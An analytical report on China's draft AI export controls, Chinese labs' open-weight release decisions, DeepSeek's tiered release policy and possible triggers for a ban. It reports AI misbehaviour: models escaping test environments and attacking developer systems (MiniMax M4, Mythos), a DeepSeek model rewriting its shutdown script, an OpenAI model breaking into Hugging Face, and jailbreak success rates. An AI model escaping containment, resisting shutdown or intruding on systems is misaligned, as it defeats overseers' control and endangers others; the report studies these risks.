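Yuyuan Tantian lists three criteria the ministries would use to decide whether to restrict a large model: more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the global top ten. Meeting one is apparently enough. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, joins them with "or", and Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports simply that models above 2 trillion parameters would face restrictions.

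The top-ten test is the hardest to apply. Neither Yuyuan Tantian nor the ministry's spokesperson names a ranking, and different rankings put different models on top. If officials count models rather than companies, three American companies with several versions each could fill all ten places, leaving even the best Chinese model unrestricted. A model's place can change within weeks as competitors release new models, and a developer may not know where its model stands until outside testers have tried it. But a ranking adjusts automatically as the field advances, whereas officials will have to raise the fixed limits as ordinary models grow.

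The ministries would ban the export of models of any size trained on China's "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". These are the two most protected classes in Chinese data law. Core data is the more sensitive, covering matters such as national security and the main supports of the economy. The ministries have reason to worry, because a model can memorise parts of its training data and a foreign user might extract them. The rule will be hard to enforce because officials can't get a list of training documents from a model's weights, so they will depend on what the developer tells them or on its records.

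The ministries' draft would restrict exports of AI agents above a certain level of performance and ban exports of high-performance agents built specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). The draft list also includes designs for AI chips and the high-speed links that join chips into large clusters.

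Two entries deal with hacking. According to Xinhua, companies could not export technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and they would need a licence to export technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. These entries could matter more for open weights than the size limits do, because many general-purpose models, such as GLM-5.3, can both find flaws and build attacks on them.

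The spokesperson did not say whether a general programming model counts as malicious-code technology. If it does, companies could no longer publish many of their best models, which would contradict the ministry's promise to encourage open source. It seems more likely that officials mean purpose-built attack tools, in which case the ban would not cover the models that testers have found most capable of hacking. The ministry could compromise by applying the ban to general models that score above a threshold on hacking tests, but it has not announced one.

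### Qwen3.8-Max and the two numerical limits

Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max in August. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each token. Suppose Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 36 trillion it used for Qwen3. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the training compute would be

6 × (95 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

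That is less than a quarter of the compute limit. To reach the limit, Alibaba would need

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 95 × 10⁹) ≈ 175 trillion tokens,

more than four times as many. The estimate leaves out later training stages, such as practice on problems with checkable answers, but these would have to use over three times as much compute as the main stage to make up the difference. Yet the model has more than 2 trillion parameters, so the parameter test catches it anyway.

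The two limits give different results because Qwen3.8-Max is a mixture-of-experts model. The parameter limit counts all of the experts, while training compute depends on the few that process each token. Most large Chinese models use this design, so they will usually reach the parameter limit first.

The compute limit may not apply to any current Chinese model. Estimates by Luong and Epoch AI put Qwen3-Max, last winter's DeepSeek and Kimi models, and even OpenAI's GPT-5 below the limit, and Grok 4 at about five times the limit.

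A company could also design a model to stay under both limits. One with 1.9 trillion parameters, 200 billion of them active, would need

6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

for the same 40 trillion tokens. It would take twice as much compute as Qwen3.8-Max and might well be stronger, but only the top-ten test could catch it.

Alibaba won't need a licence for Qwen3.8-Max, because the ministries exclude technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A successor of the same size could need one if its weights are still private.

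### A public release gets easier treatment than many private ones

The spokesperson's test for an export is whether restricted technology moves out of China. A user abroad who sends questions to a server in China receives answers, but the model's weights stay in China. API access, websites and apps therefore fall outside the controls, even when the model behind them is restricted. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, describes this as the difference between using an AI service and receiving the technology.

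Publishing weights moves the technology abroad, so the draft covers it. But the ministries would grant an automatic licence, which the spokesperson said would let a company export almost as soon as it files. The table shows how the ministries would treat a restricted model, based on the spokesperson's answers.

| What the company does with the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | No licence |
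| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | No licence |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Installs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Publishes again what is already public | No licence |

Oddly, this makes it easier to release a restricted model to the whole world than to a single foreign customer. Suppose a bank in Brazil wants a private copy of a restricted Alibaba model. Alibaba would have to apply for an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse. If Alibaba published the same weights for anyone to download, it would get the licence automatically, and the bank could download them too. The technology would then be public and outside the controls.

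The difference makes sense if the main purpose is to support open source, which the ministry gives as its second reason for the AI entries, after safety. The ministry offers the same automatic licence to Chinese companies that have their chips made abroad, do joint research with foreign resources or help set international standards. The difference makes less sense as a way to keep dangerous models from criminals, because a foreign bank is easier to check and hold responsible than an unknown person who downloads a model.

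Even with an automatic licence, MOFCOM would learn of a large release before it happened. It could also replace the automatic licence with an ordinary one without first having to establish that uploading a file counts as an export, because Chinese officials propose to treat publication as an export. They could easily have copied the exemption for published weights in the Biden administration's abandoned rule of January 2025, because CCID, a Chinese state think tank, had translated the rule by May 2025 in the hope of helping government departments.

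In its explanations, the ministry doesn't mention requiring a safety test for the automatic licence. It also doesn't mention a waiting period between filing and release, which officials would need to examine a model themselves. In this respect, the draft is looser than the tiers that Chinese legal scholars have proposed, which would require frontier models to pass a security assessment first.

Closed models keep a small advantage. ByteDance can sell foreign customers access to Doubao without filing anything, while a start-up that publishes a restricted model has to apply for a licence, even if it always gets one. The paperwork matters little as long as officials issue the licence at once, but a wait of several weeks would hurt a start-up that had already set a launch date.

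### The registrations so far

DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration by 22 October, six days after the announcement, according to Yuyuan Tantian. The account wrote that both companies had then completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. It did not name the models, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment, Stan reports.

English-language reports made this sound like official approval. In Stan's translation, the two companies obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", and ChinaTechNews refers to China's "approval". The Chinese post describes only registration formalities, which is consistent with the announcement. DeepSeek's models were already available worldwide long before October.

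The case suggests that companies treat an open release as something to register, though the wording of the announcement leaves room for doubt about whether they must. Publishing weights under a permissive licence lets people abroad use Chinese technology, so it could count as licensing that technology for use abroad. But the registration form has fields for a recipient, a country and an expected value, and a model that anyone can download for free has no single recipient and no price. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, the lawyers who took part in the drafting, told Yuyuan Tantian that they were waiting to see whether clearer instructions would follow.

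It isn't known whether Moonshot registered Kimi K3.1 Pro. The duty to register was in force when the company published the weights on 4 November. Yuyuan Tantian's post, which named only DeepSeek and MiniMax as having registered, had come out thirteen days earlier, and neither Moonshot nor MOFCOM seems to have commented since. Moonshot would have had to register if the model met one of the draft's tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model in the world at the time, so it may have been in the global top ten, depending on the ranking used.

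Moonshot has been asking large foreign cloud providers for a share of their revenue from Kimi K3. A similar agreement for a new model would license Chinese technology for use abroad, and companies must register such licenses. If Moonshot signed the agreement after publishing the weights, however, it could argue that the technology was already public and that it did not need to register the deal.

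### Easier exports for some countries

The ministry promises "more convenience and support" for exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the body China set up in Shanghai in July. The exports must serve capacity-building, technology sharing or joint work on rules. The spokesperson gave no details, so it isn't clear whether members would get automatic licences, faster decisions or only more favourable consideration.

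Members gain nothing from this when they download public weights, which any country can do, but they could gain if they wanted a restricted model that its developer had not published. Brazil, for example, is a member and has agreements with Huawei and iFlytek on computing and language models. A Brazilian ministry that asked for a private copy of a restricted model might get it more easily than a ministry in Germany, which is not a member.

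Giving WAICO members better treatment than other countries would fit poorly with how state media present the rules. In the same post, Yuyuan Tantian describes the Chinese standards as transparent, non-discriminatory and based on objective measures. It also criticises the United States for setting export limits by country, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for proposing an alliance of democracies that would control the supply of AI technology. The Chinese size limits do apply equally to every destination, and China could defend the preference by saying that any country may join WAICO, which was not true of the highest American tiers.

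### Safety, know-how or bargaining?

The ministry puts safety first among its reasons. The spokesperson warned that AI systems that write malicious code could attack critical infrastructure, defence and government networks, and that non-state groups might get hold of them. The timing partly supports this, since officials began talks with companies a few months after Anthropic announced Mythos. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that models like Mythos had worried Beijing. Exempting API access from the restrictions is also reasonable on safety grounds, since the company keeps control of the model.

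But only a few of the entries concern misuse. Chip designs and interconnects, for example, don't help criminals hack hospitals. The general limits for large models are based on size and overall ability, so they can cover a model that isn't especially good at hacking and miss one that is very good at it.

Yuyuan Tantian argues that testing a model for dangers takes far fewer chips than training one, and that open weights let many more researchers and governments do that testing. This is a good argument for basing the rules on test results. The ministries have instead chosen limits that an official can check without running the model. These limits are easy to administer, and could still help identify models that deserve a closer look, provided those models are then tested.

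Protecting Chinese know-how explains more of the list. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, said the catalogue would help prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The solar entries fit this explanation, since Chinese companies lead that industry. The spokesperson's promise to remove technologies once they are no longer advanced also fits, because an outdated tool for writing malicious code could still do harm, but there would be little know-how left to protect.

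The registration duty covers sales of ownership and foreign takeovers. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) notes that China had already acted against one takeover in April 2026, when it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of the AI agent developer Manus. A takeover can transfer engineers, training methods and data, while published weights reveal much less about how a company made them. The duty therefore also suggests that officials may want to keep know-how at home while still letting companies publish finished models. This doesn't explain the stricter treatment of private copies, though, since a foreign customer would also receive only the finished model.

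The evidence that China wants a bargaining chip is more circumstantial. In 2025 China announced export controls, including extraterritorial rules on rare earths, then suspended them on 7 November after talks with Washington. The suspension was to last until 10 November 2026, according to Chambers' *International Trade* (2026), a legal guide. MOFCOM published the AI draft 25 days before the suspension was due to end. A few weeks before the draft came out, the two governments had set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, so American officials had an obvious place to raise the subject.

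The ministry calls the revision routine and denies that it targets any country. Gradient Flow dates the talks with companies to June, the month the US Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. If officials started after 12 June, they may have been responding to that order, but Yuyuan Tantian says only that they started in "the first half of the year".

The AI part of the draft gives China little leverage over the United States. Americans can already use Chinese models through APIs or download them, and the ministries propose to keep both routes open. Rare earths gave China more leverage because foreign factories had few other suppliers. The draft would strengthen China's position in negotiations more if American companies believed that Beijing might withdraw the automatic licence, since many of them now build products on Chinese weights and expect the next version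 to be free too.

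## Are Chinese labs holding back their strongest models?

Some are. Alibaba has kept most of its largest models closed since September 2025, and Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance mostly sell their best models as services. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai usually publish theirs, though Z.ai held one back for two weeks in August 2026 because it was good at hacking. In December MiniMax launched a flagship model without releasing its weights, and promised to publish them after safety tests. The same day, DeepSeek released a policy that could lead it to keep a dangerous model closed.

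### Flagship releases since September 2025

The table shows when companies launched their main language models and how long they then took to publish the weights. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) traces Alibaba's turn to closed models, ChinaTalk covers the spring's other closed releases, and Lv covers the closed releases of 13 August. The details of MiniMax M4 come from TrustList's *MiniMax M4*.

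| Launch | Model | Weights | Delay | Licence | Reason given for closing or delaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | closed | – | – | best versions reserved for paid access |
| Spring 2026 | GLM-5-Turbo (Z.ai) | closed | – | – | none reported |
| About 1 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus (Alibaba) | closed | – | – | as for Qwen3-Max |
| April 2026, final version 13 August | DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | none reported | MIT | – |
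| 13 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | open | none reported | MIT | – |
| By July 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | closed | – | – | none reported |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | open | 10 days planned | own licence, large hosts need a deal | none reported |
| Announced 19 July 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | open | 25 days after announcement | own licence, large hosts need a deal | none reported |
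| 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | open | 14 days | own licence, largest hosts need a security review | hacking ability |
| Weights 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | open | not known | not known | none reported |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | closed | – | – | none reported |
| 3 December 2026 | MiniMax M4 | promised | "within weeks" | not announced | safety evaluations |

Four of the five closed models are Alibaba's. The fifth is GLM-5-Turbo from Z.ai, which had already published GLM-5, the main model in that series. The turn to closed models in the spring was therefore mostly a change at Alibaba, although its models were the most downloaded in the world.

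The table leaves out companies that rarely publish a flagship. Tencent sells its top Hunyuan models through its cloud. Baidu kept ERNIE 5.0 closed while publishing older models, then opened two ERNIE 5.5 Flash models in November. Adding Hunyuan, ERNIE 5.0 and ByteDance's Doubao would bring the count to eight closed models and six open ones.

The best video models are mostly closed. ByteDance sells access to Seedance 2.0, and Kuaishou, a short-video company, does the same with Kling 3.0. Alibaba published the weights of versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its Wan video model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and people downloaded them more than 30 million times. It then offered versions 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 only through its API. Over 100 developers supported a request on GitHub for the weights of Wan 2.5, but Jordamøn found that Alibaba still hadn't published them by April.

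### Money

ChinaTalk argued in April 2026 that Chinese labs were closing their models because they needed revenue. If so, labs should be charging for their largest models, which cost the most to train, and giving away small ones to attract customers. Alibaba has done this, promising to keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes" while selling access to its best ones. It split the Qwen4 series the same way in November.

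Alibaba also wants $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. Jordamøn calculates that this would take growth of more than 40 percent a year, compared with 34 percent in the quarter to September 2025. Alibaba planned to supply Qwen3.6-Plus through Wukong, a new platform that runs AI agents for companies and connects to its workplace app, DingTalk. Releasing the weights for free would have let other cloud companies offer the same model to those customers.

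A shortage of money explains the start-ups' behaviour less well. It would have led the labs with the least cash to close their models first, but Alibaba, the richest company in the table, closed the most. What a company stands to lose seems to matter more than how short of money it is. Alibaba has a large cloud business to protect, while a start-up may have few customers until its free model makes it famous.

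API revenue still gives start-ups a reason to keep models closed. Technicians at Moonshot said the research team preferred open models while the marketing team wanted the income from closed ones, according to a May 2026 article in The Strategist. Two months later the company launched Kimi K3 with public weights and a revenue-sharing licence.

In June, Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as "Pure Open", with an MIT licence and no regional limits, according to SemiAnalysis. By the end of August, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai had all written their own licences for their largest models, with conditions for big hosting companies. These licences are good evidence for the money explanation, because they let a lab publish its best model and still earn some of the income from other companies' sales.

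Stock listings are harder to connect to the choice. MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 48 percent after it launched M4, according to Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026). The company had promised to publish the model's weights but hadn't yet done it, so the rise doesn't show whether investors prefer open or closed releases.

### Delays for safety

Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3's weights was apparently the first that a Chinese lab had publicly attributed to safety. A researcher at the safety organisation Concordia AI knew of no earlier case, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

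Z.ai wrote in GLM-5.3's model card that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The surprise can only have been partial, because Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The biggest gains were in building attacks, a later and more dangerous step than finding flaws.

Z.ai used the two weeks to test the model with selected partners and add protections. It screened risky requests, monitored the model's activity and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights. Z.ai acknowledged on X that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after release. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor, concluded that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards.

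Z.ai's two-week delay was also not much longer than an ordinary commercial one. Moonshot had planned a ten-day delay for Kimi K3 without giving a safety reason, and during such a delay only the developer can sell the model. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum*, writes that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved, but considers it news that a company known for fast releases postponed one at all.

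Holding back GLM-5.3 for longer might not have kept its abilities private. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and all its gains came from further training. Another well-funded lab could have attempted similar training on GLM-5.2, though this would have been expensive. MiniMax's reinforcement learning for M4, a late training stage in which the model practises tasks and receives scores, used 20 percent as much computing power as the initial training.

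Z.ai also put a safety condition in the licence. A company that, together with its affiliates, has more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review before it sells access to GLM-5.3. Z.ai decides the review's scope and method. The condition affects only the largest cloud companies, which are among the easiest users to hold responsible. It may also help Z.ai in commercial negotiations with them. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, released a day before the main model, has an MIT licence without this condition.

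MiniMax has gone further with M4. It hopes to publish the weights within weeks, but only after finishing internal and third-party safety evaluations. It reduced some of the public model's hacking abilities and will give a separate "Cyber" edition only to approved research institutions in China. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times report, attributes these precautions to what M4 did during training and testing. The model broke published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken. It also combined several software flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems, which led the company to strengthen its defences.

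This is the clearest case so far of a Chinese lab withholding an ability because of misuse. If MiniMax publishes M4 as planned, however, people will be able to retrain it and may restore some of the missing skills.

Earlier voluntary commitments required less. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, joined foreign companies in promising not to deploy a model if it could not keep the model's severe risks below limits it had set. The promise has no separate rule for releasing model weights. The pledges that 17 Chinese companies made through an industry alliance that December cover testing and transparency, but set no level of danger at which a company must keep a model closed.

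### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on frontier risks from open weights. The company still intends to release open weights, mainly under the MIT licence, but it will now approve those releases separately from releases on its website and API, because a model that is safe enough to run on DeepSeek's servers may not be safe enough to download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy is said to be China's first of this kind written specifically for open weights.

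DeepSeek will compare each new model with the best open-weight model and the leading closed ones. It will compare them separately on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, because a model that is average overall can still be the most dangerous in one area. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) summarises the three tiers.

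| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the best open-weight model | ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | at or above the best open-weight model, but below leading closed models | analysis against DeepSeek's "red lines", measures to reduce risk, approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | at or above leading closed models | committee approval and documented evidence of a safety margin below the red lines |

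All models must be tested without the filters that DeepSeek runs on its servers. Filters can change the results. In an evaluation by Concordia AI about a week earlier, one DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without filters, compared with 12 percent with them.

Z.ai's published scores give an idea of how the tiers might work. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known software flaws, the scores were:

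- Kimi K3: 80.0
- DeepSeek V4 Pro: 83.3
- Claude Fable 5 (closed): 83.8
- GLM-5.3: 84.5

By this test alone, DeepSeek's V4 Pro would have been in L2, half a point short of L3, and GLM-5.3 in L3. But on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and Fable 5 78.0, which would put GLM-5.3 in L2. DeepSeek has set no numerical limits, so its experts will have to decide which tests matter most.

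The tiers also depend on what other companies do. If Moonshot publishes a more dangerous model first, a DeepSeek model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. The limit for L3 rises whenever American companies release a better closed model. Only the red lines could set a fixed limit, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of how close a model comes to them.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including people from management, product and operations as well as safety and law. DeepSeek requires the teams that test models to be independent of those that release them. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Liu (2026) doubts that companies will always keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek has not yet had to apply the policy to a new flagship.

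### State pressure

The timing of releases suggests that officials did not want labs to close their models. The Commerce Ministry held talks with companies in June and July 2026, and Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported on 8 July that analysts thought a change in regulation might be imminent. Over the next five weeks, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, DeepSeek released the final V4 Pro and Alibaba published its first open Max model. The closures of September 2025 and April 2026 came before the talks. The export rules drafted in October would also exclude technology already public through open-source releases, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

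The evidence of pressure to publish is better. Alibaba announced on 19 July that Qwen3.8 would be open, two days after Xi Jinping called for openness in a speech in Shanghai, and The Strategist considers the speech the likely reason. But Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Alibaba may have been responding to a competitor instead. If the pressure came from the government, it didn't last, because Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed four months later.

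Official statements allow for both open releases and restrictions. In the statement from the Shanghai meeting, the chair called an open-source ecosystem important for spreading AI, but also asked governments to "respect enterprise's independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property. People's Daily celebrated the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November as the world's largest open-source model. In December, the state-run Global Times approved of the new restrictions at MiniMax and DeepSeek, quoting an academic who described them as "stricter release thresholds" rather than a retreat from open source.

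Official rules may have influenced MiniMax's plan to restrict the Cyber edition to Chinese institutions. Doing so would avoid the October draft's limits on exporting hacking technology, though MiniMax may also find domestic users easier to vet.

### The April forecast

Between 13 June and 28 August, four Chinese labs published the weights of five flagships, including some of the best models in China. ChinaTalk had expected the remaining open releases to come mostly from labs that were "not quite at the Chinese frontier", and had argued that even a spectacular DeepSeek V4 would not change the other labs' finances. In November, the strongest open-weight model in the world was also a Chinese start-up's flagship.

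ChinaTalk was right that free releases alone would not pay for training, but it did not foresee the new investment or the licences that require large hosts to pay. Its forecast has been more accurate for Alibaba's language models and for video models. A reader commented under the article that China was starting a years-long shift to a mix of open and closed models. The releases since then fit that prediction better than they fit a general move to closed models.

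### Models that outsiders can't see

The table can include only announced models. A lab could train a stronger one and use it privately for months without outsiders knowing. In the leaked transcript of his meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder said the company runs the same model it publishes, but outsiders can't check this.

Some companies have revealed a little about what they hold back. Moonshot tested Kimi K3.1 Pro against a similar version whose hacking skills it had not weakened. MiniMax made M4 by training specialist models in 28 fields and merging them, so it may still have specialists that are better than M4 at particular tasks.

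CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) reports that MiniMax also has an internal model, MIM, that broke several ciphers and is available only to vetted researchers. Global Times says M4 broke the ciphers, so MIM could be a separate model or a less restricted version of M4.

DeepSeek's policy could create more such differences. If a model is too risky to publish, the company may pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to iFeng's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek could then publish a flagship's weights on schedule while keeping a more capable version for itself.

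## What could lead Beijing to stop the release of a powerful model?

The most likely trigger is probably a cyberattack that does serious damage in China and that investigators trace to a Chinese open-weight model. Even then, officials could choose a milder response than a ban, such as a delay that gives defenders time to repair their systems. So far, there is no public report of the government blocking a release, although Chinese companies have published models about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, which alarmed Chinese officials in 2026.

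### How China reacted to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had already found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media program, and had broken out of a restricted test environment. Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, which included Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix their software first. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates early Chinese reactions, few of which questioned the model's abilities. A columnist for the technology site GeekPark defended Anthropic's caution. Founder Park, which belongs to GeekPark, suspected that the caution was a sales strategy and wrote that "collecting protection money makes money too".

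Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC worried that Glasswing members could learn early of serious flaws Mythos had found in open-source software, while Chinese companies had to find them on their own. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals rely heavily on this software. The disadvantage is partly temporary, because anyone can install a repaired version once the software's maintainers publish it.

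Chinese policy specialists were slower to take up the subject. In unofficial talks in May, the Americans wanted to talk about catastrophic risks, but the Chinese participants still mostly discussed chip restrictions, model filing and content rules, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*.

In June, Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said China needed its own version, according to OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. He feared "one-way transparency", in which Americans could probe Chinese systems at will and China could not respond in kind (Quartz, 2026). Zhou also had a commercial interest, as Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026) reports that he promoted 360's own product in the same speech. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech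 Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that other security companies and state universities were building defences based on AI agents and specially trained staff.

Chinese officials privately feared that the United States could use Mythos as an offensive weapon, and they resented having no access to it even for ordinary work, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen put threats to political security first among six risks and criticised foreign "closed-source ecosystems".

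For Chinese officials, fear of Mythos could therefore be a reason both to support open models and to restrict them. Zhou wanted a Chinese equivalent, and an open one would give Chinese defenders the tool that Anthropic had denied them, but it would also give that tool to everyone else. Concern about Mythos was one reason officials discussed limiting foreign access to Chinese models that summer, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

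### A cyber threat to Chinese systems

Webster expects officials to curb open releases only when the risks they cannot reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. For hacking, he asks whether any attackers have the skills, computing power and motive to attack China and lack only a better open model. If none do, a ban would do very little to protect China.

ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a discussion from July 2026, suggests two groups whose hacking could lead Beijing to stop a release. Scam gangs in Myanmar want Chinese citizens' personal data, and rich opponents of the Party could pay for the hardware to run a model and publish whatever secrets they stole. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, points out that China has never had a leak on the scale of WikiLeaks, and that foreign reporting on leaders' family wealth in 2012 changed how officials treated foreign news. A hacker abroad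 could leak secrets without having to organise anyone on China's monitored platforms, an obstacle that dissidents face.

A high score on hacking tests has not been enough to stop a release. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks. Three days later Beijing Daily, the capital's Party newspaper, praised it in *北京自研大模型网络安全能力实现重大突破* (2026) as a major breakthrough that could help protect digital infrastructure. The newspaper doesn't represent the security services, but the article suggests local officials saw the model as an achievement.

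Early access for defenders is the obvious alternative to a ban, and Z.ai's partners had about two weeks with GLM-5.3 before the weights came out. Whether that is long enough depends on how fast people repair their systems. Suppose they fix half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days. After two weeks, the share still exposed would be

2^(−14/30) ≈ 72 percent,

and after 90 days it would be 12.5 percent. Some repairs take much longer. Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk mentions serious flaws in Microsoft's code that went unrepaired for eight years before attackers used them.

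A ban would appeal more to Beijing if important Chinese systems would take years to repair. State-owned companies are a likely weak point, since their security is notoriously poor, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Officials could instead ask developers to weaken a model's hacking skills before release, as Moonshot and MiniMax have done voluntarily. The company could then keep its launch date, though someone could try to train the skills back in.

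### An attack abroad

China's reputation could suffer if people blamed a Chinese model for a disaster abroad. Webster compares this to the recriminations over Covid-19. Ottinger's example is a cyberattack that shuts down a Chinese-built nuclear reactor, perhaps in Pakistan. Such an attack would hurt both a friendly government and a Chinese export industry.

Investigators would first have to connect the attack to the model. In September, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product, and identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Anthropic could investigate the group because it was using Anthropic's service. If the group had run Kimi on its own computers, Moonshot would have had no records to examine, and Chinese officials could have questioned any claim about which model was used.

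A ban would also have to be useful after the attack. It couldn't remove the model already in use, so it would protect people only from later, stronger ones. It might still reassure an angry partner country. An accusation from Washington would probably influence Beijing less than a partner's anger because, according to Geopolitechs, many Chinese analysts suspect that American safety proposals are meant to slow China down. Some also fear that joint tests would let the United States gather intelligence on Chinese companies.

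Officials could instead order Chinese hosting sites to remove the model, require stricter tests for its successor, or help victims repair their systems. Z.ai has already started a programme of free security audits for important open-source projects.

### A biological or chemical demonstration

Webster thinks a proof of concept, even one confined to a laboratory, could capture leaders' imaginations. A ban would make sense only if it showed that the model gave people practical help they couldn't easily get elsewhere, and that the developer couldn't remove this ability without ruining the model.

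The second condition is harder to meet in biology than in hacking, where the dangerous skills overlap with ordinary programming. Most customers would hardly notice if a developer left detailed research on dangerous viruses out of the training data, so filtering the data would hurt companies less than a ban. Webster notes that Chinese rules already cover several stages of development, including training data, so officials could add such a requirement to them.

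A model's refusals alone would not be enough to prevent misuse. In July 2026, a Chinese data company and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics published tests of 38 Chinese and foreign models on 313 high-risk science questions. Direct requests for harmful help succeeded 7.6 percent of the time. When the testers disguised the request with an invented scenario and added examples, the success rate rose to 53.8 percent, according to China Science Daily's *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布* (2026). Of the answers the models gave, 55.1 percent were both fairly reliable and highly open to misuse. These written answers don't prove that anyone could have carried out the work in a laboratory.

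### A loss-of-control incident

The first widely reported case came from the United States. In July 2026 an OpenAI model in an internal test found software flaws, planned a route and broke into Hugging Face, according to *全球AI安全实战化大考 中国开源方案打入前三* (2026), from the Beijing news site Qianlong. Qianlong asked who would set limits when AI began to act on its own, but used its headline to celebrate a Chinese open-source system's top-three place in a security ranking.

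Beijing Daily also used what was apparently the same break-in to promote Chinese open models. When commercial closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack records, the company reconstructed the attack with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Some Chinese experts expect China to learn from accidents that happen first in America, but the lesson in these two articles was that open models are useful for defence.

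China has since had a smaller incident of its own, when MiniMax's M4 attacked the company's systems during testing. Nobody has reported a government order in response.

A model that resists control is dangerous even on its developer's own servers, so a ban on publishing weights would only partly solve the problem. Publishing them makes it worse, because nobody can then correct or shut down every copy. Officials would have the strongest reason to ban a release if the behaviour persisted after retraining and the model could also copy itself or obtain computing power without help. Liu reports that DeepSeek's new policy distinguishes between a model's ability to deceive people and its tendency to do so. If a model had only the ability, officials might accept further training and testing. Webster, citing Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, says a major incident could lead Beijing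 to stop the most advanced open releases without closing all the others.

### ChinaTalk's three scenarios

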